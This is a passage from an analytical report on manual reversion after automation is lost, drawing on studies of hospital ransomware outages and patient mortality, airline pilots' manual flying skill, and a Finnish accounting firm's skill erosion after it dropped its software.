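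Hillel Yaffe did less work overall during the eight weeks. It averaged 143 operations a week, 59 percent of the 2019 figure. Emergency visits fell to 84 percent of their 2019 level, while heart catheterizations, which doctors often use to find and open blocked arteries, held steady at about 27 a week. Managers had stopped all procedures that were not life-saving and had senior doctors decide which patients needed tests or a bed.

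These percentages are only a rough guide to the manual throughput share. IT staff restored the laboratory system in the week after the attack and the imaging archive a week later, so the hospital did not do all of this work by hand. Ambulances were also taking patients elsewhere, which reduced demand. Weekly emergency department visits were lowest two weeks after the attack, at just over 1,500 compared with about 2,500 normally.

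### Staff who had never used paper

Moore and colleagues report that many Irish staff had never recorded care on paper because they had always worked with computers. More experienced colleagues had to train them to use the new forms while also treating patients. This worked in 2021 because the health service still employed people who had worked without computers.

The study does not show how much harm the inexperience caused, because Moore and colleagues did not count the staff who were new to paper or compare their errors with those of experienced colleagues. The participants were also volunteers from services that the attack had hit hard. Still, inexperience is probably common. Dorosti, Soheili and colleagues write in *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* (2026) that nurses frequently lack the formal training they need for such attacks.

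The attack barely affected Irish services that still kept paper records. One participant called the effect "negligible", and in some residential homes staff had more time to sit and talk with residents. The comparison with computerized services is useful because the services lost their computers at the same time and under the same management. But it exaggerates the advantage of paper, because those still on paper were mostly outside hospitals and did less urgent work.

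Hillel Yaffe had plans, training and simulations for emergencies, including a total computer shutdown, but staff still took two to three days to produce a full set of forms. Abbou and colleagues now recommend that every department keep printed sets of blank records, and that staff practise basic tasks without a network, such as finding a consent form or viewing a scan. US rules require hospitals to plan for the loss of electronic records, but Hillel Yaffe's experience suggests that a plan does not guarantee a quick switch to paper.

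The Irish fallback also had to last far longer than the short outages its designers had expected. One participant described working days of more than 16 hours, and staff in the focus groups found the attack more stressful than the entire COVID-19 pandemic up to then. Four to five months after the attack, one participant estimated that productivity in digital work was still down 30 percent.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

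*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best estimate of how many patients such attacks kill. An earlier working paper with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes the data and method. The researchers used a security company's records, a government register of data breaches and news reports to compile a database of 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these attacks, 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the database to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The claims show when each patient entered and left hospital and whether the patient died there.

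The researchers measured the loss of activity with an event study, which lines hospitals up by the week of the attack instead of the calendar date. They calculated how much each hospital's volume had changed since the week before the attack, then subtracted the change at hospitals that had not been attacked. For example, if admissions fall by 22 percent at an attacked hospital and by 2 percent at the comparison hospitals, the estimated effect of the attack is a drop of 20 percentage points. The comparison hospitals were in the same state but a different referral region, because nearby hospitals might have been receiving diverted patients. As a check, they also compared attacked hospitals with ones that were attacked at least five weeks later. The method relies on the timing of attacks being close to random, and none of the hospital characteristics the researchers tested consistently predicted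 the timing.

Hospital volume fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. McGlave and colleagues found that emergency patients arriving by ambulance fell by 26 percent and outpatient revenue from imaging by 44 percent, with no detectable change in the number of clinicians at work. By the time patients returned, some hospitals had probably restored their main systems, while others had got better at working without them. The claims data cannot be used to distinguish the two.

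The mortality analysis concentrates on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. A hospital under attack can turn away new patients, so the people it admits that week may be healthier or sicker than usual. It did not choose its existing patients with the attack in mind. The calculation is a difference between two differences:

$$\text{effect} = (m_{A,\text{during}} - m_{A,\text{before}}) - (m_{C,\text{during}} - m_{C,\text{before}})$$

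Here $m$ is the share of patients who died in hospital, $A$ marks attacked hospitals and $C$ marks comparison hospitals. "During" refers to patients still in hospital when the attack began, and "before" to those admitted in the previous five weeks whose stay had already ended. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, and the subtraction removes that difference if it is similar in both groups of hospitals. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics.

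The 95 percent confidence intervals below are calculated from the standard errors that Neprash and colleagues report. The relative intervals do not include uncertainty in the average mortality.

| Comparison hospitals | Average mortality | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) | Relative increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched hospitals, not attacked | 3.74% | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) | 34% (11% to 57%) |
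| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) | 38% (14% to 63%) |

With the matched hospitals as the comparison, an increase of 34 percent means that about 50 patients in every 1,000 died instead of 37. That is 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, or one for every 79 people in hospital when the attack began. The interval runs from 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000, so there is good evidence of an increase but only a rough estimate of its size.

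The relative increase also depends on the baseline, though the number of extra deaths does not. The 3.74 percent is an average for all patients in the sample, most of whom had already left hospital. Before any adjustment for illness, patients still in hospital were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die than those whose stay had ended, so the normal risk for patients still in hospital was probably around 5 to 6 percent. An extra 1.27 points raises that risk by between a fifth and a quarter.

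Straw and colleagues report that the study attributes 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients to the attacks, or about one a month over six years. Dividing those totals by the two estimated increases implies that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in hospital when an attack began. The toll among all patients is probably higher, because the claims cover only people in traditional Medicare, which leaves out most younger adults and children.

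The result depends somewhat on which hospitals the researchers include. Two large attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack system, hit several hospitals at once. Without these attacks, the increase relative to matched hospitals is 1.15 points, with an interval (−0.03 to 2.33) that just includes zero. In the working paper, which used a broader set of unmatched hospitals, the corresponding increase was 0.77 points and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

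A more serious doubt is whether the rise in hospital deaths means that more people died overall. If an attack delays the transfer of dying patients to a hospice or their homes, more of them will die in hospital even if the total stays the same. McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths up to 30 days after discharge, but this result is too imprecise to settle the question. The estimated increase was 0.17 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.2, which is compatible with no extra deaths and with nearly as many as the in-hospital figures suggest.

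### Neighbouring hospitals as part of the fallback

A hospital that diverts ambulances relies on another hospital to have beds, staff and working computers. Planners overestimate its capacity for manual reversion if they count the patients it can send away but ignore the hospital that has to treat them.

In May 2021, ransomware struck a group of four hospitals in San Diego County with about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments run by a different group, whose systems were working normally, and compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and after.

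Daily visits to the two departments rose by 15 percent, from 218 to 251, and ambulance arrivals over the four weeks rose by 35 percent. The median wait for a treatment space rose from 21 to 31 minutes. Admitted patients spent a median of almost 14 hours in the department, up from about 10. The number of patients who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled, from 158 to 360.

The median time from arrival to a brain scan did not increase for stroke patients, even though confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The departments seem to have protected care for their most urgent patients while others waited longer or gave up waiting. Some of the extra demand may have had causes other than the attack, because daily visits in the month after it were still 10 percent above their level before it. The study did not compare these departments with others elsewhere or measure deaths.

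McGlave and colleagues found the same displacement nationally. When they repeated the event study for whole hospital markets, emergency visits hardly changed, so nearby hospitals must have absorbed nearly all the patients the attacked hospitals lost. About 4 percent of US hospitals were attacked between 2016 and 2021, but about a quarter of hospital markets were affected.

Neprash and colleagues found no evidence of higher mortality at neighbouring hospitals. For patients already in other hospitals in the same referral region, they estimate an increase of 0.13 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. A rise as large as the one at attacked hospitals is therefore unlikely across the region as a whole. A substantial increase remains possible at the nearest hospital, which may take the largest share of diverted patients, because the interval there runs from about −0.9 to 0.9.

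An average over all patients can also hide harm to a small group. Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken by ambulance to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent during the attack. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 percent, so the fall may be based on very few people. Harm to this group is still plausible, because a few minutes matter so much in a cardiac arrest.

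Rural hospitals have fewer hospitals nearby to take their patients. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) used the same database and found that first-week admissions fell by 14.7 percent at rural hospitals and 16.9 percent at urban ones. Emergency visits fell by 10.0 percent at rural hospitals and 19.3 percent at urban ones, and outpatient visits by 35.3 and 22.0 percent respectively. Volume recovered within two to three weeks at both. The journey to the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as long from rural hospitals. Emergency visits may have fallen less there because patients had nowhere else to go. If so, rural hospitals need more manual capacity than urban ones because they cannot divert as much work.

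Diversion also fails when neighbouring hospitals lose their systems at the same time. The HSE shut down its computers nationwide, so public hospitals could not rely on sending patients to one another, and the HSE turned to private hospitals for urgent cancer treatment. The CrowdStrike update caused problems at hundreds of US hospitals in one morning. A hospital that counts on its neighbours therefore needs to know whether they depend on the same supplier as it does.

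### Separating the attack from the fallback

Some of the harm in these cases came from weak manual reversion, and some would have happened however well staff worked on paper. Both kinds occurred in Irish radiotherapy. Treatment stopped because no one can deliver radiation by hand. But staff also could not identify the patients they needed to warn, and clinicians had to reconstruct some very high doses from memory. A printed patient list and treatment plan would have helped with both problems.

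Downtime procedures cannot prevent harm from stolen patient records. After a hacker stole therapy notes from the Finnish psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and blackmailed patients, one of them died by suicide.

The mortality study's main result concerns patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, so longer ambulance journeys cannot explain it. The remaining possible causes are mistakes and delays in paper-based care, the loss of machines that have no manual substitute, and changes in when patients are discharged, and the estimate combines the effects of all three.

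Comparing mild attacks with severe ones also fails to separate the effects of disabled equipment from those of a poor fallback. McGlave and colleagues found a larger rise in mortality, of 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 severe attacks, defined as those where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. Those attacks may have disabled more equipment. But a hospital with a good fallback might have avoided diverting ambulances, so its attack would not have counted as severe. Duration matters too. Dameff and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in mortality during the 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, but that attack lasted less than a day and recovery was fairly quick.

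A better test would compare hospitals that lost the same systems for the same time but differed in how recently they had practised on paper. The Medicare claims and the attack database don't measure practice. Records of harm are also incomplete. Moore and colleagues report no evidence that care immediately after the Irish attack harmed patients, but outages can disable the systems that staff use to report incidents, and some hospital workers wrote on Reddit that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke up.

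The mortality figures are probably too pessimistic for a hospital that is considering switching off a system. It could print records beforehand, postpone planned operations, bring in extra staff and keep its scanners and monitors running. The HSE chose to shut down its network, but in an emergency and without those preparations. A planned shutdown could still become dangerous if it lasted months, since the Irish staff were exhausted well before their systems were fully back.

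## Airline pilots and manual flying skill

The hospital attacks reveal little about how much practice helps. Airline pilots are easier to study because researchers can put them in a simulator, switch off the automation and count their mistakes, and because some pilots fly by hand much more often than others. The FAA estimates that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

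### What manual flying covers

An airliner has several automated systems, which pilots can switch on and off separately. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director shows the pilot where to steer. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. An alerting system reports faults.

Pilots can fly by hand with different amounts of automation still in use. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the flight director steers by hand while following its guidance, like a driver following the arrows on a satnav. Without the flight director, pilots fly on "raw data", which means they read height, speed and heading from the instruments and work out each correction themselves. If they also lose the flight management computer, they have to keep track of where they are and what comes next.

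To fly manually, pilots need the hand control to steer smoothly, and they have to scan the instruments in a steady pattern so that no reading goes unchecked for long. They also have to think ahead, picture the aircraft's position, calculate heights and distances, and decide which instrument to believe when two disagree. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's guidance to airlines, counts all of this as part of manual flying, along with talking to the other pilot and to air traffic control.

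Pilots lose different flying skills at different speeds. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' hand control and scanning had held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal situations.

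Airline pilots do not go four months without flying, but they spend most of each flight watching a computer fly the plane. They could maintain their thinking skills by checking its calculations during the flight. Casner and colleagues investigated whether they do this.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying a 747-400 simulator around Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A second pilot carried out each participant's instructions but gave no advice. The researchers counted an error as significant if, for example, the participant strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

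All 16 pilots had trained extensively on raw data early in their careers, but only two said they still practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating by ground radio beacons, which the flight management computer has largely replaced. The table shows some of the results. The hand-control rows cover arrivals flown on raw data, during which each pilot had three assignments of each kind.

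| Skill | Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control and scanning | Keep to the course | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Hand control and scanning | Keep to the altitude | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Hand control and scanning | Keep to the speed | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Navigation | Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Navigation | Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Navigation | Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
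| Navigation | Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Diagnosing faults | Hold altitude when the altimeter is wrong | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Diagnosing faults | Hold heading when the heading indicator is wrong | 6 of 16 (38%) |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots missed four of the 48 assigned speeds and one of the 48 assigned altitudes. Flying by hand was somewhat less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble flying by hand during the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown versions, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

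The pilots had trouble navigating because they lost track of the plan, not because they forgot how the equipment works. All but one tuned the beacon and flew to it. But four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error.

For the fault tests, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the problem. When they made the pilot's altimeter lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 followed the faulty one until they had left their assigned altitude. The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Fifteen pilots worked out the problem, but 15 also let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the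 stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power.

Seven of the 16 pilots had practised with puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes in their airlines' regular training, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that this practice does not carry over to other failures. Bainbridge had recommended training in general strategies for the same reason.

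The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it can't prove that the weaker skills had declined. It had no comparison group of pilots who still navigate by radio beacon every week, and some of the errors may reflect a hard task at an unfamiliar airport with an unhelpful colleague. The researchers did find a clue that disuse was the cause. They asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that pilots keep the skill by following what the computer does. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and inattentive pilots may be worse navigators for other reasons.

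The reassuring result for hand control also depends on the pilots having once mastered it. Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if flight schools cut back on basic hand-flying and instrument work.

### How well hand control lasts

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, is less reassuring about hand control. The researchers asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand on raw data. Radio beams mark the correct path to the runway, and needles in the cockpit show how far the aircraft is from it. The study divided the pilots into four groups by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (short-haul or long-haul).

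Grouping the pilots by rank and fleet helps separate recent practice from long experience. Captains have usually flown for longer than first officers, while short-haul pilots make many more landings a month than long-haul pilots. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and the long-haul pilots flew worse. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

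Ebbatson (2009) came to a similar conclusion in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in England. Airline pilots flew a demanding task by hand that included level flight, an instrument approach and a missed approach, and a pilot licensing examiner graded them. A significant proportion flew poorly. Recent hand-flying influenced the pilots' performance more than long-term manual experience did, and it particularly affected their control of airspeed.

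Ebbatson also measured how the pilots moved the controls. A record of the flight path alone would hardly distinguish a pilot who follows it with a few small movements from one who follows it with constant corrections. Expert pilots told him that they can predict how the aircraft will respond, so flying takes up little of their attention. A rusty pilot who constantly corrects probably has less attention left for navigating or dealing with a fault. Poor manual control could therefore contribute to errors that look like failures of thinking.

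The three studies agree that pilots lose some skill when they stop practising, but disagree about whether hand control declines. Much of this disagreement may come from how the researchers measured hand control. Casner and colleagues would count no error for a pilot who drifts 8 knots either side of the correct speed, while a study that averages every deviation would score that pilot worse than one who stays within 2 knots. Casner and colleagues also had a small sample, with only two pilots who still practised on raw data, so their study was very unlikely to reveal an effect of practice.

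Casner and colleagues accept that pilots' manual control gets rusty but saw few errors serious enough to matter in operation. Ebbatson's examiner judged pilots' flying less favorably, though the task was deliberately challenging. The missed approach figures from the 747 simulator suggest that both could be right, because rusty pilots cope on a routine arrival but struggle when a lot happens at once. Manual reversion after a failure is more likely to resemble the missed approach than the routine arrival.

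None of the studies followed the same pilots while their amount of practice changed. Airlines do not assign pilots to long-haul fleets at random, and the fleets differ in aircraft and working hours as well as in how much practice pilots get. Still, two separate studies found that recent flying matters more than career experience, which makes total hours a poor measure of how well a pilot flies without automation.

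### Two approaches that went wrong

Ebbatson's thesis opens with an accident to an Airbus A321 arriving at East Midlands airport in England. The weather was fairly good, and the crew chose to fly the approach by hand. They switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust but left the flight director on. Because they had not selected its approach mode, it gave them no cue to descend, and the aircraft was soon slightly too high. When they noticed, they turned off the flight director and continued the approach using raw data.

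They had enough distance left to correct the error safely, but the pilot could not steady the aircraft. It swung about the approach path and lost too much speed. The pilot had to raise the nose unusually high to slow the descent over the runway, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail, causing substantial damage. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft that predated the accident. They noted several issues with the flight but mainly criticized the pilot's manual flying, which they judged inadequate and a significant contributor to the accident.

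This was an easy case of manual reversion, since the crew chose when to fly manually and every system worked. A mistake in setting up the automation caused a minor deviation, and poor manual flying turned it into an accident. The pilot had expected to follow the flight director's cues but no longer had them partway through the descent.

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed just short of a runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilots thought the autothrottle was maintaining their speed, but it was in a mode that did not. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, investigators found that the crew had not properly understood the automation, had let the speed fall because they were not monitoring it well, and had failed to abandon the landing properly. The investigators also blamed fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which the manuals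 and training had not explained well enough.

The Asiana crew had taken over part of the work without realizing that they now also had to control the speed, so more practice at steering would not have been enough to prevent the crash. An organization that switches off one of several connected systems faces the same danger if its staff do not know which tasks they must now do themselves.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

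Regulators set a minimum amount of recent experience. Under the US rule, *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR (the online federal code), airlines may not use a pilot who has not made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. Takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator count. Pilots who fall short must make three of each under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

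The European Union's current rule (EUR-Lex, 2026) is similar and specifies that the pilot must have been the one flying. Relief co-pilots, who take over only during the cruise, can qualify with three flights in that role and need not land.

Neither rule sets a minimum time for flying by hand. A pilot who flies manually for five minutes on each of three flights gets only 15 minutes of practice in three months. The rules also focus on hand control, the skill that probably lasts longest. A pilot can satisfy them without navigating unaided or deciding which of two instruments is wrong.

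In the United Kingdom, the CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* requires each pilot to pass an operator's proficiency check, which is normally valid for six months. US airlines must train pilots to fly a list of manoeuvres by hand, including recovery from a stall or a bounced landing, and flight without reliable airspeed readings, the fault that half of the 747 pilots struggled with. A 2013 rule added some of this training, and airlines had until 2019 to comply.

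The FAA warns that checks of manual flying may overstate pilots' skill, because pilots know many of the exercises in advance and repeat them often. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. A test that begins only on the final approach, with the aircraft already set up to land, checks little beyond hand control. For the same reason, the FAA wants pilots in a fault exercise to continue to the landing instead of stopping once they have stabilized the aircraft.

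Regulators mostly offer advice about practice on ordinary flights. The FAA's non-binding guidance encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The FAA says the captain should decide when, based on weather, traffic and fatigue. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless sound scientific evidence supports them. The studies of pilots show that recent practice helps, but a quota would also require evidence of how much practice is enough.

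A bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2013), similarly reminded airlines to include manual flying in simulator training and, when appropriate, on real flights, to balance the use of automation against the need to keep the skill. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) revised that bulletin in June, and its recommendations are still voluntary. The new version advises pilots to assess the risks of flying manually, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a report in the aviation training press. The A321 accident illustrates those risks, because the crew had chosen to fly by hand with passengers on board. Practice in a simulator avoids this danger but costs money and takes pilots away from work.

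### Evidence on whether this is enough

The 2016 audit found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. In 2013, the agency had urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to do so, but it had not checked whether they did. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and reviewed 19 of their simulator training plans. Only five plans specifically mentioned monitoring, the task at which the Asiana crew failed.

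The auditors also cited a 2010 study by the independent Flight Safety Foundation that scored pilots' manual flying on a five-point scale. A score of 4 met the FAA's standard. The pilots averaged 3.2 on takeoffs, their best manoeuvre, and 2.4 on holding patterns, the oval circuits aircraft fly while waiting to land. The Foundation attributed the low scores partly to a decline in manual skill.

This evidence is old, and the training rule has since taken effect. But the FAA's newer guidance does not require airlines to report how much their pilots fly by hand, so the gap the auditors found remains. Airlines could probably measure this themselves, because many already collect flight data for safety programmes.

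In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) argues that current rules still do not require regular manual practice between periodic checks, and that the checks often test manual flying only briefly, as part of a larger exercise. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, examined 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which crews lost control of an aircraft in flight. Reports on 41 of them (56 percent) cited poor manual skill, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs.

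That figure is weak evidence of lost skill because the category could include a pilot who had practised the week before but was startled. A collection of accidents also leaves out flights where the pilot took over successfully, so it cannot show how often manual reversion fails.

Leonidov also uses a model of forgetting to work out how often pilots should train:

$$R(t) = R(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $R(t)$ is the skill that remains after $t$ months without practice, and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that thinking skills decline by 30 percent in four months and sets the minimum at 80 percent of the original level. On those figures, a pilot would fall below the minimum after about two and a half months. He attributes the 30 percent to Casner and colleagues, but their paper contains no such figure, and their experiment could not have produced it because it tested each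 pilot only once. The model is a reasonable way to think about training intervals, but the interval of two and a half months is unsupported.

More recent reports show that the industry is still worried, but they do not measure the problem. Halldale quotes a speaker who sees pilots "more and more often" overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate. Barsanti (2026), in *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Flight Operations Panel (FLTOPSP)*, lists "automation dependency" among the subjects the UN aviation agency's panel discussed in 2025.

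### Why safer flying does not settle the question

Automation has probably made flying safer overall, and some people may conclude that declining manual skill is an acceptable trade-off. The inspector general says automation has contributed significantly to safety. Even in the 747 simulator, pilots kept to their assigned altitudes more reliably with the autopilot on. Leonidov's 73 cases come from reports covering about 450 million flight hours, or roughly one case per six million hours. More hand-flying would expose passengers to additional small errors every day to prepare pilots for something very rare.

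This is a good argument against going back to less automated aircraft. It does not determine how much pilots should practise in the aircraft they have. A simple calculation separates the two questions:

$$\text{accidents} = n \times p$$

Here $n$ is the number of times per million flights that pilots must suddenly take over, and $p$ is the chance that they fail. Suppose automation cuts $n$ from 100 to 10, but lack of practice raises $p$ from 1 to 5 percent. Accidents still fall from 1 to 0.5 per million flights, so automation has made flying safer. If practice brought $p$ back down to 1 percent, the rate would fall to 0.1, so practice would prevent four in five of the remaining accidents.

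These numbers are invented. Whether more practice is worthwhile depends on the real ones, including the cost of simulator time and the risk of practising on passenger flights. Pilots also have to practise the right skills, because hand-flying on a clear day with the flight director on does little for their ability to navigate without the computer or diagnose a fault. Casner and colleagues suggest more frequent practice at those tasks, possibly on inexpensive computer-based simulators, or having pilots follow the automation more actively. Like Bainbridge, they doubt that people can keep watching a system that seldom fails.

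Manual skill lets a crew finish a flight safely after a failure, but an airline that had to fly everything by hand would probably have to run fewer flights, even with well-practised pilots. Above 29,000 feet, air traffic control can separate aircraft vertically by 1,000 feet instead of 2,000, but airlines have to use the autopilot to fly that close together. The inspector general also counted more than 1,550 US flight procedures that rely on automated navigation.

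## An accounting firm that switched off its software

Accountants at a Finnish firm discovered what they could no longer do only after their managers removed the software that had been doing it. Unlike airline pilots, who have to pass regular checks of their flying, the accountants had no regular check of their skills. Because the managers chose the date and had time to prepare, the case is more useful than an outage or an attack for judging whether an organization could give up an automated system on purpose.

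The fullest account is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023). They call the firm AccComp and use invented names for its staff. AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit they studied did the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with a lot of complicated equipment.

When a company buys something that will last for years, such as a lorry or a turbine, its accountants spread the cost over those years as depreciation. In Finland the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return, so the accountants also have to track the difference.

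Suppose a company charges €10,000 a year for a machine in its accounts but claims only €6,000 a year for tax. After five years it has €20,000 left to claim, but that figure is right only if somebody recorded the difference correctly every year. If the company has thousands of machines, old mistakes are hard to trace. The first report on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), adds that the law and the tax office give little practical advice on recording these differences, and that accountants learn to do it mainly by doing it.

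### What happened after the switch-off

Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand. The firm then bought specialized software that calculated the depreciation, matched the accounts to the tax figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. The reports had often contained errors, but now the tax office seldom had questions about them.

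In 2015 senior managers decided to put the whole firm on one standard accounting system, and they dropped the fixed-asset software to simplify their IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets. Managers did not fully realize how much the old software did or how heavily the accountants relied on it. As Rinta-Kahila explained in Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the firm expected its fixed-asset accountants could do the work without the software.

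The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old one did. The project left out what people called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences to the assets. The accountants, now working in Excel, did not know that anyone had to do this, so nobody did.

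Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. In the 2018 paper, one accountant says it took a year to notice. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The accountants could not fix the problem themselves, so AccComp hired consultants from the old software's supplier, who reconstructed the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

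AccComp had lost the skill in all three ways an organization can. Sue, an accountant who had handled fixed assets before the software arrived, had been deskilled and now felt unsure how to do it. Her colleague Amy had never done the work without the software, so she had never acquired the skill. The firm had also made one accountant the "key user", responsible for keeping everyone else's knowledge up to date, but that accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

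### How the firm recovered

The accountants first worked out what the old software had done. They could still open an offline version with the records of long-standing clients, and they copied its report into Excel to trace how the software had calculated each figure. They also read the law and the software manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases, sent the accountants on outside courses, and had them write manuals for the next person. Training, previously optional for everyone but the key user, became compulsory.

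By mid-2017, about two years after the switch-off, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, according to interviews, though nobody tested them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also do not report how much work the team could do by hand, but the effort took time away from other work. One accountant who had done mostly basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

Several things made the recovery easier than it might be elsewhere. The supplier was still in business and willing to help a customer that had just left. The old software followed fixed rules, so the accountants could trace its steps, which would be much harder with a machine-learning model. The mistakes could also be corrected later, whereas a hospital ward could not spend two years relearning how to give drugs safely.

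The accountants pleaded for the automation to come back. Managers refused at first, because they thought the skill should belong to the accountants and not to an IT system. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, offers a reason why such a refusal might matter. In his mathematical model, people choose whether to work with AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and work done with AI is worth $b$. A population of experts adopts AI only if $b$ is above 1. Once everyone depends on AI, a person who gives it up starts with almost no skill and may go back to AI before relearning enough for anyone to want to copy them. The population returns to unaided work only if $b$ falls below a much lower threshold, roughly

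$$b^* \approx \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the speed of relearning relative to how often people switch between the two ways of working. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the threshold is about 0.29, or 0.32 in Lambiotte's more exact calculation. If people relearn twice as fast, the exact figure is 0.49. At any value between the threshold and 1, people who have come to depend on AI keep using it even though experts would do better. The speed of forgetting does not change the threshold.

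The people Lambiotte describes make their own choices, while AccComp's accountants had to follow their managers' decision. The accountants may have kept practising while they were worse off because they could not return to the software. If an organization lets each employee decide when to stop using an AI system, most of them may soon return to it.

### What one case can support

The researchers found the case by chance. In November 2016 they were interviewing 13 AccComp employees about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the old software. The researchers returned in 2017 and 2020, and also spoke to two managers at the software supplier and an official of the national association of accounting firms. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, totaling about 25 hours, and collected 11 online documents. In the follow-up interviews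 they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the accountants used it first.

Only four of the interviewees had lost skill themselves, and all of them described the software years from memory. Some details differ between the papers, such as how long the firm used the software (more than a decade in the 2018 paper, seven years in the 2023 paper). Nobody tested the accountants' skill before or while they used the software, so it is unknown how much they lost or how quickly.

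The accountants could not correct the figures once they knew about the problem, which is better evidence of lost skill than the missed allocations. A competent accountant could have missed the allocations by assuming that the new system handled them, in which case the fault lay with a badly planned change of software.

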